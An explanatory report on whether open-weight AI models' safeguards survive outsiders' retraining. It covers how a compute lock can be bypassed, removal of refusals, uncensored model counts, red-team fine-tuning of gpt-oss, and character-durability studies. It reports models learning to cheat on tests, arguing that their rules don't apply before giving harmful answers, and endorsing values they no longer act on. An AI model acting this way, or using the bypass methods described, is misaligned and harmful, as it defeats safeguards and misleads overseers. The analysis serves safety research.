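The third column counts only the extra training text and the recalculation. The fourth also includes the time the chip wastes on many small operations, which better software can reduce. For Qwen3-0.6B, a standard compiler cut the difference in time per training step from 24-fold to about 5-fold. Since the locked model also needed 4.8 times as much text, κ would be roughly 25 instead of 109 for an outsider using that compiler.

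Locking lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU score by 15 points, so it failed the requirement that a locked model be "almost as good as the original". Sakamoto and colleagues attribute the loss to too little distillation for a model of that size and to a mismatch between their text and Alibaba's. Their own models lost little on MMLU, but they had scored about as well as guessing before locking, so the test could not have detected lost knowledge. On three easier tests, locking lowered their scores by at most 1.7 points.

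Locking also slows ordinary use. With custom software, the locked Qwen3-8B took about 1.2 times as long as the original to process a 32,768-token prompt, and nearly six times as long to process a 128-token prompt.

The protection depended on the task. When the researchers fine-tuned their own models on harmful answers, the locked versions needed 1.9 to 3.2 times as much text to reach their best loss as the unlocked versions needed to match it. They did not check whether the models then gave harmful answers. When the task was to label sentences as positive or negative, both versions needed about the same number of steps, so the lock slowed an outsider only by making each step take longer. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that the models could already tell the two kinds of sentence apart and had little left to learn.

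Longer chains also added less protection than they should in theory. The researchers tried chains of 1 to 142 steps on their own 1.7B model. Given the same amount of text, every version learned about equally badly, though the longer chains took more time. The researchers think the new layers don't suit the usual training methods. If so, outsiders might overcome that part of the lock by developing better training methods.

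### Attempts to get around the lock

Sakamoto and colleagues also tested attacks by someone who knows how DLR-Lock works. They tried LoRA on the attention layers alone, at five learning rates. It ran out of memory unless they recalculated intermediate values, and its best loss was 2.64, compared with 2.50 for full fine-tuning of the locked model and 2.34 for the unlocked one. Keeping the learning rate constant, instead of lowering it over time, did not help either.

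In a more serious attack, the outsider reverses the locking by training ordinary MLP blocks to imitate the chains, which produces an unlocked model. The locked model only has to produce outputs, so its slow backward pass doesn't matter. On Qwen3-0.6B, this took slightly more computation than locking the model had, and about 50 times as much as one ordinary fine-tuning run. The copy was still improving when the tests ended, so a full recovery would take more. The copy was also better when trained on the text the developer had used for locking, reaching a perplexity of 15.2, compared with 15.7 and 16.1 for two versions of another web collection.

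The researchers did not test unlocking only some of the blocks, which they expect to take more computing than one of the other two approaches and less than the other. They also did not test abliteration, which Kuo and colleagues used to remove refusals from other defended models. Abliteration needs no backward pass, so DLR-Lock may do little to stop it.

As of early December 2026, nobody other than its developers seems to have published a test of DLR-Lock. RepNoise and TAR also did well in their own developers' tests, so DLR-Lock's results are provisional.

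### What a tenfold lock would cost each side

Suppose κ is 10 and a change takes 20 GPU-hours on the original model. An outsider with the locked weights needs 200 GPU-hours to make the same change. The developer kept an unlocked copy, so it still needs only 20.

Suppose that recovering an unlocked model takes 1,000 GPU-hours, 50 times as much as an ordinary job. An outsider who wants only one change will use less compute by leaving the lock in place and spending 200 GPU-hours on the change. But recovery saves 180 GPU-hours on every change, so by the sixth change it takes less compute overall. If that outsider then shares the unlocked copy, the next person needs only 20 GPU-hours per change, the same as the developer, so the lock no longer gives the developer any advantage for that release.

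The developer needs more than 20 GPU-hours if it wants to publish the corrected model, because it has to lock the new version too. Locking Qwen3-0.6B took more than 40 times as much computation as one fine-tuning run. At that rate, locking would add over 800 GPU-hours, and the developer would use about four times as much computation as the outsider who fine-tuned the locked model directly. Starting from the previous version's chains might reduce the computation needed, but the Apple team did not try it.

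The developer's advantage comes from having the unlocked copy, not from owning more chips. If someone stole and published that copy, anyone could make the change in 20 GPU-hours. If the developer lost it, the developer would need 200, like any outsider. DLR-Lock is therefore consistent with the claim that anyone holding open weights can in principle do whatever the developer can, because the difference in compute depends on keeping the unlocked copy secret.

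### Fine-tuning and pretraining costs

Whether a tenfold increase deters anyone depends on the original price. Ai2 has published unusually detailed costs for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the first reasoning version with 32 billion weights took about 56 days, 47 of them for pretraining, on 1,024 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that is $2.75 million. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) breaks down the GPU-hours by stage. For a much smaller job, FinLoRA's *Resource Usage and Cost Analysis* gives the cost of fine-tuning a model for finance with LoRA on four cheaper chips, at $0.26 per hour each.

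| Job | GPU-hours | Cost | Cost if κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinLoRA, one LoRA run | 60 | $15.50 | $155 |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-training for ordinary chat | 7,128 | $14,000 | $143,000 |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-training for reasoning | 96,561 | $193,000 | $1.9 million |
| Olmo 3 32B, shared base model | 1,120,912 | $2.2 million | – |

The chat post-training took less than 1 per cent as many GPU-hours as training the base model. The range is even wider when larger models are included. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, or about $4.2 million at the same price of $2 per hour.

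A lock that makes retraining ten times more expensive would deter few people if it raised the cost from $15.50 to $155. A rise from $14,000 to $143,000 would stop many hobbyists and small groups. For the reasoning job, a tenfold increase would bring the cost close to that of training a new base model, and no lock can stop someone willing to pay for that.

These figures cover only the final runs. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments and failed runs took 82 per cent of the GPU-hours used to train Olmo 3, and more than 90 per cent in every post-training stage. A lock also increases the compute needed for failed runs, which hurts outsiders who have to find their own method. Outsiders can avoid many of those failures by following a published recipe, though recipes for ordinary models may not work well on a locked one.

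### Who a compute lock stops

A rich rival or a state could easily run even the locked job that needs the most computing in the table. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for a single training run lasting 90 to 165 days. With 40,000 H100s, the locked reasoning job would take about a day if the work divided evenly among them.

The price is likely to fall for everyone else. Cheaper chips reduce what the outsider pays, but they leave κ unchanged because they help the developer equally. NVIDIA advertises up to four times as much throughput from its Blackwell chips as from the generation that includes the H100. In that best case, the outsider's 200 GPU-hours would become 50, though each hour on the newer chip may cost more. Software is also improving. *MegaTrain* describes a way to train models with more than 100 billion weights on a single chip, partly by storing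 intermediate values only once every several layers. An expert could also write and publish a faster backward pass for DLR-Lock.

DLR-Lock makes all fine-tuning take more computing power, so an attacker can't avoid the extra computation by disguising harmful data as harmless. But a hospital adapting the model to its own records or an academic studying the model's safety would face the same obstacle. Both may have less computing power than a serious attacker and may be less willing to use an unlocked copy posted online by a stranger.

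## What outsiders and developers do with released models

Hugging Face is the main website where developers publish open weights, and users publish modified versions there too. Casper (2025) said in a November talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, that a simple search of the site turned up about 7,000 models that people had deliberately stripped of their safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026) put the number at more than 6,500 in July 2026, in the Transformer news article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

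These figures come from different searches, so they do not show a decline. Neither figure separates new models from copies of old ones. The security company 10a Labs made a more careful count for *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). It used mostly keyword searches to find 17,727 candidates published between January 2024 and March 2026, and had an AI model sort them.

| What the search found | Number |
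|---|---|
| Models whose safeguards someone had removed | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of those models | 8,164 |
| Blends of such models with others | 547 |
| Harmful datasets | 178 |
| False matches | 5,367 |

Nearly a third of the results were false matches, and two thirds of the rest were compressed copies, which run on cheaper computers. A raw count therefore greatly overstates how many times someone has removed a model's safeguards. It is also a poor measure of use. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports a similar total of 11,598 models, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, but the ten most popular accounted for at least 14 per cent of all downloads.

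Publication counts are better evidence of how little skill it now takes to remove a model's restrictions. Until November 2025, people published about 89 newly unrestricted models a month. Then someone automated the process, and the rate rose to about 338. Size has not been much of an obstacle either. In November 2026, Stokel-Walker found an uploader advertising an unrestricted version of one of the strongest open-weight models.

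The copies also make these models hard to withdraw. Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to break into computer systems, and in October 2026 the site took down a model that its creator had marketed for cyberattacks. But 10a Labs points out that removing one upload leaves the copies on other accounts and websites.

None of this shows how much harm the models do. 10a Labs found 1,643 published programs that used or recommended them, and classed a quarter as clearly malicious. The rest could have had legitimate or harmful uses. People who remove safeguards say they only want a model that answers every question. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering the modified models to everyone is a different matter.

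The counts also can't show whether well-made safeguards against tampering would hold, because the developers of the original models had hardly tried to build any. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared eight large developers. Seven had released the weights of at least one model: OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. The institute recorded "No tamper-resistant safeguards" for all seven. It listed no released weights for the eighth, Anthropic. The weakness of the available methods may explain why developers hadn't adopted such safeguards. Casper said the best methods applied after pretraining withstood a few dozen steps of harmful fine-tuning, or "maybe a couple hundred at best".

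### Retraining for political, ethical and commercial reasons

Some outsiders retrain a model openly and lawfully because they disagree with its developer. When asked about topics censored in China, DeepSeek's R1 responded with Communist Party messaging, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1*. The American search company Perplexity released a retrained version, R1 1776, in February 2025.

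Perplexity's experts identified about 300 censored topics, and the company built a classifier to find questions on those topics among its users' prompts. Perplexity said it kept only prompts from users who had given permission, according to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*. This produced 40,000 prompts in several languages. TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release* reports that Perplexity trained the model on them with NVIDIA's NeMo software. In *R1 1776*, the description published with the weights, Perplexity says it tested the result on more than 1,000 examples, using human and AI graders, and that the model kept its reasoning ability.

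R1 has 671 billion weights, so Perplexity needed at least nine 80-gigabyte chips to hold it at one byte per weight, and more to train it. Perplexity did not need DeepSeek's training data, graders or cooperation. It calls the new answers unbiased, but the same procedure with different answers could push a model towards any government's views.

A much smaller project changed a model's ethics. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning used LoRA and 3,000 synthetic texts to train a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to care about animals. *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), a paper from the same group, starts from that version. The model has eight billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a single chip is enough for this kind of training.

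Companies also pay for such changes. 10a Labs describes an AI service that commissioned a version of a 24-billion-weight model made by the French company Mistral. The new version was meant to rarely refuse requests, and its reported refusal rate was 2.2 per cent. Other people then published 73 repackaged copies of it, and the service had no more control over those copies than Mistral had over its original.

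### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release

OpenAI expected outsiders to retrain gpt-oss, so Wallace and colleagues first acted as a well-funded attacker and tried to make the model as dangerous as they could.

They began by rewarding the model for answering harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it did as well as before on a test of graduate-level science. They then trained it separately for biology and for hacking. For biology, it worked on questions from public and internal collections and could browse the web. For hacking, it used a computer terminal to work on 264 challenges from security competitions.

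The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. If the retrained gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it would presumably fall below that level too.

The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of the four main biology tests and did worse on the other three. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. It did worse than o3 on every hacking test. In simulated computer networks, all the models failed completely unless they had hints.

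Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. Neither helped much with hacking, because gpt-oss had never refused those tasks and browsing rarely turned up anything useful. It failed at hacking mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches. An outsider with similar resources could therefore easily remove the restrictions OpenAI had trained into the model, but would find it much harder to add new skills.

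OpenAI had also roughly halved the text from several biology collections in gpt-oss's pretraining data. This seems to have had little effect, because gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. Halving the text on a subject is a far weaker measure than removing it, as *Deep Ignorance* did.

The results helped persuade OpenAI to release the weights. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what outsiders could achieve with more varied data, better tools or further pretraining on the missing biology. But they did not retrain the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

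That reassuring result also applies only to a model of that generation. In September 2026, Stokel-Walker reports, Anthropic found that GLM 5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. In a separate set of tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were removed.

### The release of Inkling

The American company Thinking Machines also assumed that outsiders would retrain its models. In Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published on 31 July, the company explains why it released two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It tested them in three ways:

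- **Internal tests** covered weapons-related science, hacking and other misuse, including harmful requests made through text, images and sound in 17 languages.
- **Outside testers** had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous scientific and hacking abilities, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage.
- **A fine-tuning study** tried to bring out the most dangerous abilities that the models could have after retraining.

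The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This comparison is sensible for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. But the standard gets looser with every release. If ten models in a row each scored two points higher on a test of dangerous ability than the one before, each might seem to add little risk, yet the tenth would be 20 points above the starting level. Wallace and colleagues warn developers about this and recommend considering total risk as well as added risk. Thinking Machines likewise says that being no more dangerous than existing models is not sufficient, and that it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use.

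For more capable models, the company proposes widening access in stages. It might first offer a monitored service, hosted fine-tuning or access for vetted security teams, and publish the weights only once the evidence supported doing so. This gives defenders time to prepare while the company can still withdraw the model.

Thinking Machines also wants to find out whether a model can be generally intelligent without being dangerous. It is interested in reducing abilities that depend on specialised knowledge, by choosing the pretraining data or by later training, but calls this "an active research question rather than an established solution". Filtering pretraining data has had some success with biology. Hacking may be harder to separate because it relies heavily on ordinary programming and planning. OpenAI's results suggest the same, since gpt-oss fell short mostly because it lacked general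 skill.

### Replacing a released model's character

Outsiders can change a model's whole manner as well as its refusals or political answers. Maiya and colleagues' published method requires few of the original developer's resources. GLM 4.5 Air, a larger model that is also open-weight, supplied examples of each character. Each small model then wrote 12,000 more training texts per character.

To measure the results, they told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which it had chosen. Another AI model then guessed the choice from the answer. After 25,000 choices, they could rank about 150 traits by how strongly each model favoured them. Before training, the rankings for the models from Meta, Alibaba and Google had an average correlation of 0.44, where 1 would mean identical rankings. After all three had learned the "loving" character, the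 correlation was 0.87.

On five standard tests, training in the loving character changed most scores by about three points at most, though one model lost seven points on a truthfulness test. Training in the hidden saboteur lowered scores more, with Llama's general-knowledge score falling from 67 to 54 per cent, perhaps because the training rewarded subtly wrong answers. All three models had fewer than ten billion weights, so the experiment does not show how much data a much larger model would need.

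Maiya and colleagues tested whether their characters could withstand hostile prompts, but not more training. A developer can't assume that resistance to one implies resistance to the other. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that two models can seem equally good at something when training ends and then differ greatly after further fine-tuning.

### Whether trained traits survive

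A model's traits seem to survive later training best when that training is unrelated to them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes models that had learned good or bad behaviour partly from descriptions of AI in their pretraining text. Further training on multiple-choice questions and Python programming left that behaviour roughly unchanged.

Seawell and colleagues compared two kinds of harmless fine-tuning on their animal-compassion model, using 5,000 examples of each. The model's compassion score was 60.2 per cent before fine-tuning and 65.2 per cent after training on programming, a difference that could be due to chance. After training on general helpfulness, it was 35.7 per cent. Nobody had tried to remove the trait, but helpful answers to everyday questions may draw on the same parts of the model as moral judgements do. These scores come from only 30 questions and one AI judge. Reinforcement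 learning lowered the score more than fine-tuning did. Across all languages, the score fell from about 44 per cent to 30 per cent after reinforcement learning on programming, and to 15 per cent after reinforcement learning on helpfulness.

Training that directly opposes a trait is a harder test. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, gave gpt-oss-20b a character based on five rules. Three were to avoid harm, be honest and never cheat on a test. The other two were to prefer American companies and certain cheeses, which were easy to measure because the original model had neither preference. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering harmful requests written as mathematics problems.

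After 60 steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82 per cent of such requests, compared with 60 per cent for the models with the trained character. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same. Continuing to reward the good character on other questions slowed the change further, but the rate of harmful answers still reached 65 per cent. A model trained without the rule against harm changed about as slowly, so the slowdown did not depend on that rule.

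In 92 per cent of the trained models' harmful answers, the written reasoning included an argument that their rules didn't apply, for example because an improvised knife was "just a small weapon". The figure for the original model was 34 per cent.

Some of the character survived outside the behaviour that the researchers targeted. When rewarded for cheating on programming tasks, the trained models learned to cheat on those, but still cheated about half as often as the original on a set of mostly written tasks. The cheese preference mostly lasted too, while the preference for America often faded. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found traits more durable because the later training in those studies did not reward the opposite behaviour. They tested only one model, and trained each version of the character once.

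Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) showed in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that a few opposing examples can largely override a model's earlier training. They trained GLM 4.5 Air on 190 million tokens of documents about an imaginary shipping charter that put fairness before profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which fairness and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. If 164 of the 8,192 examples favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time.

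Those 164 examples had unusual influence because they were the only ones that showed which motive should take priority. A developer that had also trained the model on thousands of clear examples of fairness might have got a more durable result. The experiment still shows how misleading a conversation with the model can be. When the researchers asked, the model that chose profit endorsed the charter about as often as the model that followed it.

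### How far other evidence applies to character

Evidence about refusals probably carries over well to character. A model that refuses a request is often able to answer it, just as an honest model is able to lie. In both cases an outsider only has to change which behaviour the model produces, and a small amount of training can do that. Some outsiders may not need to train the model. Maiya and colleagues also changed their models' personalities by adjusting internal representations while the models ran, much as abliteration does with refusals. This was cruder than training, because the answers were often exaggerated or less coherent.

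However, a model's character covers more than its refusals, and narrow training leaves parts of it in place. In OpenAI's test of the beneficial traits described by Jagadeesh and colleagues, training on bad medical advice also did most of its damage within medicine. The traits that remain may not protect anyone from an outsider who wants help with a single crime, since that person doesn't need to make the model dishonest about everything else. They matter more when the damage is accidental or when someone is trying to make a model consistently malicious.

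Evidence about hazardous knowledge carries over less well, because missing facts are harder to replace than examples of a character.

These tests also provide no evidence for a character that only its developer can change. Khursheed and colleagues were outsiders both when they installed a character in OpenAI's model and when they trained against it. A developer that later wanted to correct a durable character in the released weights would face the same resistance as an outsider, unless it had kept an earlier checkpoint.
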